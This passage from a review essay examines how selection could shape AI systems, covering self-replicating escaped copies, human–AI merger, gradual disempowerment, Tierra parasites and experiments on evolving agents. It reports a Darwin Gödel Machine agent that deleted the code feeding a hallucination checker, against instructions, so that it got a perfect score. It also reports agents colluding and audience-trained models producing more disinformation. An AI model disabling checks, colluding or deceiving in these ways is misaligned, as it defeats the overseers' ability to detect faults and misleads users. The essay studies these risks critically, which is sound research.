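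These are mostly yes-or-no rules, though Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. Regulators could complement them with a measure adapted from epidemiology, the average number of further copies that one unsupervised copy makes before someone deletes it. If this number is 0.8, a single escaped copy leads on average to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies in total, counting itself, and then the outbreak ends. At 0.99 the average total is 100, and at 1 or above the outbreak may never end. Even below 1, larger outbreaks create more opportunities for a variant that spreads better to emerge, so regulators would want to keep the number well below 1.

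### Questions of fact and questions of precaution

These writers disagree mostly about facts. Records of who copies AI systems, and why, could show how much of the process humans control. Researchers could test whether models behave differently when they seem to be under observation, and track any difference across successive versions. They could also measure whether more capable agents are harder to stop. Hendrycks's conclusion would become more credible if buyers in competitive markets kept choosing agents that had been found to mislead their users, and Boudry and Friederich's would if such agents reliably lost market share.

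The disagreement about precaution would remain even if everyone accepted the same estimates. Müller and colleagues appeal to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than its wording, arguing that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

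Boudry thinks this ignores the harm caution can do. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, whose pollution killed many people. During the pandemic, several governments suspended a vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He still allows a special rule for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible, and says he is open to regulating AI.

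How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as some restriction. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. A measure that does little harm can therefore be worthwhile even to someone who thinks the danger remote. A halt to AI research would do much more harm, so it would have to reduce the risk by correspondingly more. Both sides already agree on one measure that would do little harm, the three scientists' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Boudry doubts that today's techniques are leading to such agents, but he supports the ban because he too expects that they would be very hard to get rid of.

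## Whether humans and AI would keep a shared interest

People and AI systems depend on each other, though Hendrycks and his critics mostly treat AI systems as something people either control or compete with. Researchers disagree about how this dependence may change. Some biologists think it could grow until selection acts on humans and AI as a single unit. A group of AI researchers expects economies and states to depend less on people over time, and so to have less reason to serve them.

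### Humans and AI as one unit of selection

Rainey thinks people and AI could soon go through a major transition of their own and come to reproduce as a unit.

He doesn't expect people to become like bees in a hive. One society can displace another, but societies don't leave offspring societies that resemble them. A government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them to have children outside their group and split any group that met some target. Selection would then act on the groups, but only while someone enforced the rules, because individuals would gain by breaking them.

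A partnership with AI would be easier to arrange. People already reproduce and resemble their parents, and although AI devices don't reproduce, people can copy their contents. Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto a new device for each child. If some pairings of person and device then led to more children than others, selection would act on the pairings.

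For people and their devices to evolve as a unit, a child has to inherit whatever affects reproduction, such as what the device has learned about the family's health, money and choice of partners. Getting the same brand of phone isn't enough. The device's contents also have to be passed on together with the parents' genes. Rainey similarly argues that if babies got all their gut microbes from their mothers, humans and their microbes would evolve as a unit. In reality, people also pick up microbes from one another.

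Close dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions. Nearly everyone in a city depends on its power grid, but their children aren't born with new grids that resemble the old one. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* adds that selection has to act mainly on the whole and the parts have to lose the ability to reproduce independently, so cooperation isn't enough either. Rainey expects dependence to follow from shared inheritance, because selection on the pairings would favour people and devices that work better together, until the partnership no longer needed a law to maintain it.

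Today's AI assistants are far from meeting the conditions, mainly because companies keep changing them. Suppose a child receives an exact copy of a parent's assistant, and each year the company's updates replace 10 percent of what still distinguishes it from other assistants. After 25 years, about 7 percent (0.9²⁵) would be left to pass on. Stored memories might survive updates better than the model does, but the company still chooses the updates for its own reasons and applies them to every family's assistant at once.

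Selection among families would also be slow. If mothers with one version of an assistant average 2.2 children and mothers with another average 2.0, and children always inherit their mother's version, the first version would take ten generations to grow from half the population to 72 percent. That is at least 250 years, while developers change their models every few months.

Even if humans and AI fused in this way, their shared interest would be in having children. An assistant that persuaded its user to give up a career and marry early could spread whether or not the user was happier. Rainey worries instead that governments or religious groups might serve their own goals by altering what parents pass on.

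In 2025 Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, proposed a looser version. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes them imagining a global AI system that is "nonreplicating, yet unified in function". The system advises people, learns from them and probably rewrites some of its own code in response. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see: AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people train the systems that then shape their behaviour, and doing without AI may become difficult. They describe a future in which humans would supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

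These signs show influence and dependence, but not that humans and AI reproduce together. Hochberg calls such a transition "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because past transitions often reduced the autonomy of the parts but produced more stable organisation. Beehives fit this pattern, but worker bees give up most of their own reproduction for that stability. The new individual also would not have to be a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats that as a separate question, which depends on how the pair's thinking is organised.

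### AI as a part made inside the human lineage

The partners in the best-known mergers, such as the two microbes that became the complex cell, lived separately before they merged, but AI had no such separate existence because people made it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces a new part itself and then passes it from parent to offspring, so that the lineage and the part together form a new line of descent.

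Lineages often produce new things that change how they evolve but leave the unit of selection the same, as when genes duplicate, animals build dams or people invent languages. At the other extreme, transmissible cancers break away and become lineages of their own. Some experiments with microbes had a third outcome, in which mutant cells that exploited a simple group also founded new groups, and so became the group's means of reproduction.

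The paper describes three relations that people could have with AI:

- **Lasting infrastructure.** The AI doesn't reproduce, but it keeps what it learns through retraining and changes the conditions in which people live and have children. Rainey puts current language models here. Selection on humans changes, but no human–AI unit leaves offspring.
- **Independent AI lineages.** The AI reproduces and evolves by itself, then forms partnerships with people. The partners' interests could diverge, so they would need ways to punish cheating or choose other partners.
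- **Inherited AI.** Parents pass their AI on to their children, as in the device example. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

Openly released models don't quite fit the first description, because they already have descendants, although people still do the copying.

Rainey also considers businesses, which may be a more realistic case than families. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it. Franchises already do a little of this with their manuals. Competition would then favour the business–AI combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and this could happen within months. Employees would keep their jobs if they followed the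 AI's routines. The AI's success would depend on that of the business, but individual employees would be easy to replace.

Rainey warns that people might not be in charge of such a combination. In the complex cell, one of the two original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the subordinate mitochondrion. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they invented AI.

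The cell still needs its mitochondria, but a part that the whole can do without is in a worse position. For example, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla lost its mitochondria completely after it acquired bacterial genes that took over the essential work it still needed them for.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (longer version titled *Gradual Disempowerment*) that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Their central concern is people's loss of usefulness. Kulveit writes in the follow-up post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that civilisation serves people mostly because people are extremely useful to economies and states, and because culture needs people to carry it.

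Companies need workers and customers, so a business practice that ruins both tends to ruin the company too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and customs die out if the people who follow them do. Like something inherited through a host, whatever spreads through people does better if the people do well. If AI can do the work, make the decisions and even create culture, an institution can prosper while the people around it don't. Voting and consumer choice also matter less when people have less money and influence.

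According to Kulveit and colleagues, if humans lose influence in one area, they are more likely to lose it in others, because economic power shapes culture and political decisions, which in turn shape the economy. They think the loss could become practically irreversible.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't rely on taxing people's work, and that governments living on taxes from AI would be in the same position. It therefore recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to share the money. But Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has spent much of its oil revenue on its citizens. This suggests that institutions people build while their work is still needed can outlast that need, at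 least for some decades. Norway is a weak test, though, because its government still depends on its citizens in many other ways.

The cultural part of the argument is harder to assess. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise tentative review, agrees that cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. *Memetic Capture* (2026) adds that people might not notice the change, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it, and those would change too. That may be right, but then people's satisfaction can't count as evidence against the theory. A better test would compare groups that use AI heavily with similar groups that don't, judging both by preferences they recorded beforehand.

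*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, describes how harm to individuals could affect society as a whole. Suppose that teams of people and AI work faster than people alone but produce things that fit human values less well. If employers choose these teams for their speed, a growing share of important work will fit those values poorly.

### Resistance, ownership and other objections

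Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this treat people as onlookers. He says they assume that technology develops by its own logic and changes society in one direction, and that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He finds this unlikely because people have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm workers did the same in the early 1830s, and screenwriters have recently gone on strike over the use of AI. He adds that AI threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

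These examples don't all support Jedlička equally. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and he says that their direct impact was often short-lived. The writers had more success, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers will stop needing them, so a successful strike today is weak evidence that later strikes would succeed. Jedlička also acknowledges their suggestion that governments might use AI to contain a revolt.

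His point about timing is stronger. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people expect to lose their influence, they may act while they still have it. Jedlička calls a social upheaval that begins this way a "social singularity". Such an upheaval wouldn't necessarily help, because workers who lose their jobs could come into conflict with people whose income depends on AI, and those people might win.

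He also doubts that AI will spread evenly around the world, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. Uneven adoption would give some societies more time and let others learn from them. But it would protect people in the long run only if countries that kept them involved could compete with countries that didn't.

Owning the AI and collecting its profits would give people some protection, but owners can still miss out on new wealth. When the Industrial Revolution began, the English aristocracy owned most of the land and had the best political connections, yet much of the new wealth went to other people. Most people also own too little to live on the returns.

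The argument may overestimate how much depends on people being useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet many countries spend a large part of their budgets on them. Retirees can vote, they have legal rights, and working people expect to grow old themselves. It isn't clear whether these protections would survive if almost nobody worked, because no society has been in that position.

### A model of dependence

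In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use mathematics to examine when selection would favour AI systems that help people, if helping uses resources that the systems could otherwise use to copy themselves.

In their model, copies that share weights and infrastructure form a lineage. A copy that helps people gives up a fraction *c* of its resources. In each AI generation there is a probability *p* of a shock, such as a power failure or a coordinated shutdown, that hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore each helpful copy with probability *s* and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage can also restore itself to some extent. If *a* is its own capacity for restoration divided by the capacity that people provide, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful copies is

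*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. This holds when *s* is more than ½ and people give helpful copies no other reward.

The term *p*/*c* is the value of helping as insurance. Helpful copies grow more slowly in normal times, but people are more likely to rescue them after a shock. The other term is subtracted because people sometimes rescue unhelpful copies too, and because the lineage can partly rescue itself.

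Suppose shocks come in 2 percent of generations and helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. Even if people never make a mistake and the lineage can't restore itself, only 20 percent of copies help. If people's accuracy falls to about 86 percent, none do. Even with perfect accuracy, copies stop helping once the lineage can do about a fifth as much restoration as people provide.

Needing people is not enough to ensure that AI systems treat them well. If AI systems improve the world in general, every lineage benefits from the healthier and richer people who result, even lineages that did nothing to help. For selection to favor helpful systems, people have to direct their support to the systems that helped them.

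Regular rewards work much better than occasional rescues. If each reward adds a fraction *B* of a normal copy's output, and people choose which copies to reward with the same accuracy *s*, selection favours helping in every copy when (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 80 percent accuracy, and helping that reduces a copy's output by 10 percent of normal, a reward of about 17 percent is enough.

The incentive to help people can also weaken. A lineage that can invest in its own backups will stop helping entirely once backups give it more protection than helping does for the same resources. And if the number of AI systems grows while people's capacity to restore them stays fixed, each system can expect less help and has less reason to earn it. People who check which systems deserve support use their own resources to do so, while others share the benefit. Lo and Zhao show that selection can therefore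 eliminate the checking. In their version, people who check AI have slightly fewer descendants, a process that would take far too long to matter. Selection against checking is more plausible among companies, since one that evaluates its AI carefully could lose business to one that doesn't.

The insurance argument relies on copies acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If all copies of an AI model behave alike, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection will usually favour either always helping or never helping. The theoretical model also assumes the harm to people, because it counts any AI activity that isn't helpful as damaging.

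### Competition between groups that use AI differently

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, look at people's habits rather than at AI systems. In their model, some people don't use AI. Others use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves. The rest use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. These habits spread when people copy others who seem more skilled.

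The model builds on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of how skills accumulate. In each generation, everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person available. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, and the next generation imitates the best of them. The typical loss in copying is *α*, and *β* is how widely the results vary. AI reduces both, and using it as a substitute reduces them more.

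With the model's bell-like curve, the average learner's skill differs from the original's by −*α* + 0.577*β*. If *N* people learn the same way, the best of them is expected to differ by −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*). The table applies these formulas to one of the paper's settings, with 1,000 people.

| | No AI | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loss, *α* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
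| Variation, *β* | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| Average learner compared with the person copied | −0.71 | −0.53 | −0.36 |
| Best learner compared with the person copied | +2.74 | +2.76 | +1.37 |

In a well-mixed population, everyone learns from the same best person, so the habit with the best average results spreads, which is substitute use. But how fast skills improve over time depends on the best learner's results, and a population made up entirely of substitute users improves half as fast as the others. Each substitute user benefits from discoveries made mostly by people with more varied results, and these discoveries become rarer as substitute use spreads.

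Simulations show the same conflict. When a tenth of the population starts with either substitution or complementary use of AI, substitution leads to higher skill at first, but complementary use leads to higher skill after 18 generations. If both habits compete in the same well-mixed population, substitution still takes over.

Zhong and colleagues then divide 1,000 people into three groups. One starts without AI, one has some complement users and one has some substitute users. People learn skills within their group but sometimes copy the AI habits of people in other groups. The group with complement users eventually becomes more skilled, and its habit spreads to the rest. This happens reliably only if more than about 90 percent of encounters are restricted to a person's own group. The remaining encounters can be with anyone, so with three equal groups, at most about one encounter in 15 is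 between people from different groups. If the groups mix more than this, substitution spreads everywhere before the slower benefits of complementary use appear.

In one simulation, complementary use wins at 85 percent, but the stated settings are puzzling because they make both habits equally accurate. Complement users would then have the higher average skill even without groups, so the wider set of simulations is better evidence.

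The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI narrows the range of what people produce. Short experiments and studies of published writing support this, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the long-term effect on how skills accumulate. If substitute users had the same accuracy as in the table but kept the full variation of 0.5, their best learner would gain 3.24, more than in either other group. Competition between groups would then favour substitution as well. This could happen in any field where AI systems make discoveries themselves or where people use many different systems.

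The advantage of complementary use depends almost as much on skills staying within groups while AI habits can cross between them. In practice, a company can often study a competitor's best product without adopting the way its staff work. A group that uses AI as a substitute could then use other groups' discoveries, and the advantage of complementary use would shrink or disappear. The experimenters also gave the groups different habits at the start. As in the bacterial experiments, competition between groups needs some continuing source of differences between them.

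Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisations distinct and training a variety of specialised models. But boundaries between organisations also slow the spread of good ideas, including better ways of using AI safely.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of the work, but in this model competition can keep people in it if boundaries are strong. The predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about what people contribute. If human variety still leads to better work, a country or company that preserves it will eventually do well, and others may imitate it. If AI can supply the variety too, preserving human variety is a competitive disadvantage, and people would need another reason to do it. Researchers could begin to test which is true by comparing, over several years, similar companies that keep people doing the creative work with those that hand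 it to AI.

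## What happens when programs and models are put under selection

Companies take years to rise and fall, but programs can go through thousands of generations in a day, and experimenters can read every line of the programs that evolve. Researchers have put programs under selection since the 1950s, and more recently have done the same with language models. The results depend largely on what determines which variants survive. In some experiments, it is only the rules of the simulated world. In others, it is a test score, the rewards an agent has received, or the choices of an audience.

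### Programs without a goal

In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran some of the first experiments in artificial evolution, on a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) describe and rebuild his system in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*. His organisms were whole numbers in a row of 512 cells. At each step, a number *n* moved *n* cells to the right, or to the left if *n* was negative. If it landed on a cell that another number *m* had occupied, it also left a copy *m* cells from where it started.

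For example, suppose cell 10 holds a 4 and cell 14 holds a −3. The 4 moves to cell 14, and a second 4 appears in cell 7 only because the −3 was in cell 14. When different numbers would land in the same cell, a collision rule either empties the cell or writes a new number, which acts as a mutation.

Barricelli concluded that copying and mutation alone could not start an evolutionary process, and that the numbers also had to depend on each other to multiply. Groups that could multiply only together spread through the row, and some repaired themselves after damage. Others were parasites, which multiplied only next to a host pattern and sometimes destroyed it. With a single collision rule, one simple pattern eventually took over, and the row then repeated itself. Change lasted longer when he used different rules in different stretches of the row.

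Ashford and colleagues say that Barricelli lacked the computing power to test these claims rigorously, and that they have only begun to do so themselves. They also tried rules that resemble DNA. Strands that could pair with matching strands and then split produced many repeated sequences of six to eight letters, while strands that could only grow longer rarely did. This is weak evidence for the importance of symbiosis, because the strands that could only grow could not reproduce.

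*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which Ray released one 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. Its descendants shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and took turns using the processor. When the memory was nearly full, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. Programs mutated through random changes to their code. They could read and run each other's code but could not overwrite it. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, since the programs could not work outside it.

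Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions, and a single mutation was enough to produce one. A Tierra program finds its own parts by searching memory for short patterns. To reproduce, it finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much space and calls its copying routine. The mutation turned the pattern that marks the copying routine into the one that marks the end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying routine.

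When such an offspring called the missing routine, the search continued into neighbouring memory and found a complete program's routine, which the offspring ran to copy itself. The host lost nothing directly, but it now had a competitor with little more than half as much code to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, so the system deleted these parasites, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

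Several further types evolved from this start.

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine | Filled the memory |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's routine | Coexisted with the ancestor in cycles |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine | The 45-instruction parasite died out |
| New parasite | 51 | With a neighbour's routine | Coexisted with the resistant host |
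| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine and the parasites' processor time | Drove parasites to extinction |
| Social program | 61 | Only next to similar programs | Came to dominate |
| Cheat | 27 | By intercepting control as it passed between social programs | Invaded the social programs |

The hyper-parasite exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Once the parasites were gone, the remaining programs were closely related, which Ray thinks allowed cooperation to evolve. The cheats that followed fit the pattern of the fungus and amoeba experiments.

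Parasites did not always harm the community as a whole. In one trial with mutation switched off, Ray started with 20 sizes of self-copying program, and only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite.

But nothing in Tierra selected for a healthy community, because communities did not reproduce. Two of them died out after their programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. If one instruction in 1,000 is miscopied, about 92 percent of the copies of an 80-instruction program are perfect, compared with 37 percent for a 1,000-instruction program. Selection among individual programs had favoured longer ones, or at least did not eliminate them, until hardly any could reproduce accurately.

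In both systems, programs were actually copied and their code was heritable. Ray did not pick which programs won, but his settings influenced the result. Programs shrank when he gave short ones more processor time per instruction and grew when he favoured long ones, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Parasitism was possible because he let programs run each other's code. Tierra therefore shows that exploitation can evolve without anyone wanting it, but it does not show how likely this is among AI systems, whose owners can change the rules and switch programs off.

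### Agents that a test selects

Later, when two of Barricelli's number patterns competed for the same place, he had them play a simple board game called TacTix, using strategies encoded in their numbers. The winner reproduced, and over the generations the patterns played better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to agents that write software. The name combines Darwin's with that of the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

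1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test runs and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a programming test of 10 tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model behind the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as more precise editing tools and making several attempts and picking the best.

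The archive mattered because progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. A version that always built on the latest agent did less well, because one bad change held back everything after it. Another version, in which the original agent made all the changes, improved at first and then levelled off.

Choosing agents by their scores on a small test somewhat exaggerates progress. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, about seven points more than on the full test. This is to be expected, because the top scorer out of many is usually lucky as well as good. Most of the improvement was real, though. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which played no part in its selection, and it also worked better than the original agent when the researchers gave both a different language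 model.

This case also involved actual copying, since each agent began as its parent's code plus a change. Agents could inherit prompts, tools and working methods. The language model's weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents, so this was selective breeding based on a fixed test.

Later systems change some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes "Hyperagents", which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its descendants. This criterion is closer to Lewontin's condition that success be heritable.

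### Passing the test without solving the problem

Zhang and colleagues report one case of gaming in detail. In a separate run, they asked the system to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out the results of a tool it had never used. To catch this, their software inserted markers whenever an agent really used a tool. A checker then searched the model's own text for the markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool's output.

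One agent reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent by removing the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Since high scorers were more likely to become parents, the agent that disabled the check had an advantage over the one that had partly solved the problem.

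*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a mathematical population of AI models to explore what happens if such traits keep passing the test for many generations. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it scores on an alignment test and another for how much good it actually does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, whether or not anyone means to deceive.

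A model's fitness *F* is the average test score of the beliefs that the questions bring out. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *e* raised to *βF*, where *β* is the strength of selection. With *β* = 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another has about 4.5 times as many offspring. Offspring inherit the parent's beliefs exactly, except in the versions with mutation, where a few beliefs are replaced at random.

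If *ρ* is the correlation between a belief's score and its true value, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/2π.

This gives 25 percent when the test is uninformative (*ρ* = 0), about 10 percent when *ρ* = 0.8, and none when the test is perfect. In the simulations with an uninformative test, selection raised the share from 25 to about 35 percent, because it removes beliefs that score badly and half of those that score well are harmful. Changing the strength of selection barely changed the final share, which stayed between 19 and 21 percent in the runs that varied it. In this model, improving the test lowers the share far more than applying it more strictly does.

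In another version, beliefs came from three groups: good ones, neutral ones and harmful ones that score well. When the harmful group supplied 10 percent of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs ended up at 32 percent. That final figure also includes beliefs from the neutral group that happen to score well and do harm, so deceptive beliefs already made up more than 10 percent at the start.

Eicher also tried remedies. A test that became better at detecting harm over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered the models' scores. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving the test's accuracy, slightly reduced the good the models did. Combining both with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased the good done, without lowering test scores. Mutation probably helped because without it, selection can only choose among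 the beliefs present at the start.

This study used no language models. Its model assumes that copying happens and gives harmful beliefs no penalty of their own. In reality, an AI model that does enough harm may lead to complaints, lawsuits or a recall even if it passed every test, and these would also select against it.

### Agents that learn from their own rewards

An agent can also change after release by keeping a record of its actions and the rewards they earned. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a record can undo a model's earlier training. In the first experiment, a model solved mathematics problems either directly, which lost it 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, which lost it 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the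 tool where appropriate. They then let the models build up a record of easy problems, which didn't need the tool, before giving them hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, no record | After five rounds | Correct answers, no record | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
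| Trained by reward | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

This change didn't serve the models' interests as the game defined them, although Han and colleagues call it a drift towards self-interested behaviour. The version trained by reward saved about 0.2 points per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost about 0.7 through wrong answers. It had carried a habit over from easy problems to hard ones. Carrying habits over in this way is a risk for agents with long memories, but it is a different risk from selection for selfishness.

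The second experiment comes closer to selection among behaviours. Eight copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, chose in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 percent if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had either way. After each round, every agent saw what the others had chosen and earned.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8 percent of the untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion reduced the initial rate to 57.1 percent with one method and 35.7 percent with the other, but the rates rose over the following rounds. In one game, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion needed six or eight agents to succeed, early attempts failed and collusion usually collapsed.

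Collusion could have spread by imitation or by calculation. An agent that sees five colluders when four are enough can work out that it would gain by joining, even if it has no tendency to copy others. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by raising the required number after a successful round and checking whether agents still follow the majority.

Earlier training doesn't always wear off. In a third experiment, groups of agents bargained over a number that one side wanted to raise and the other to lower. Agents trained to stay on their own side did so fairly consistently for six rounds, while untrained ones increasingly conceded.

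No agent reproduced in any of these experiments, and no weights changed after the initial training. Only text in the prompt carried over from one round to the next, so deleting that text would have restored the original behaviour. It becomes heritable only if someone copies it to other agents.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the preferences of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories, all based on real material. In the sales task, for example, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different personalities, picked the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winner.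 In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

The trained models competed against their original versions on new products, candidates and stories. With the second method, Llama won 55.9 percent of the sales contests and Qwen won 57.5 percent of the social media contests, where 50 percent would be a tie. Qwen barely improved at selling. The models had been instructed to be truthful, and GPT-4o checked their messages for problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method.

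| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in a campaign | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in a campaign | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

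Most problems became more common, but the paper's abstract makes the effect look larger and neater than the table does. The abstract reports a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is Llama's change from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, about three more pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o's counts for the original model varied by more than that between repeated checks. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

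Disinformation increased most clearly in Qwen's social media posts, where it nearly tripled and repeated checks agreed closely. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was 78. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate as they became more popular.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts. Populism and misrepresentation of products again increased on average. Disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly, so what a model learns depends on which audience is choosing.

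It is also unclear whether deception helped the models win. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as a livelier style. Deception may have increased as a side effect, because a model that learns to sound enthusiastic also exaggerates more. In that case, developers might be able to remove the deception without losing customers. They could test this by training a model only on winning messages that had passed a fact check.

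In this experiment, El and Zou ran one round of selection among messages and then optimised a single model. The winning messages influenced the weights, and a company that built its next model from those weights would pass the change on. But El and Zou didn't keep a population of models or let the successful ones produce more descendants. They matched the two trained versions of each model against each other only to compare the training methods.

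### What simulated buyers leave out

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This is good evidence that the model had learned to appeal to humans as well as to GPT-4o-mini. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They bought nothing, so none of them received a product that differed from its description.

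The simulated customers couldn't catch a lie either, because they saw only the two pitches. The law-breaking agents in the earlier example spread only if their owners rarely caught them, and here the chance of getting caught was zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and can punish fabrication.

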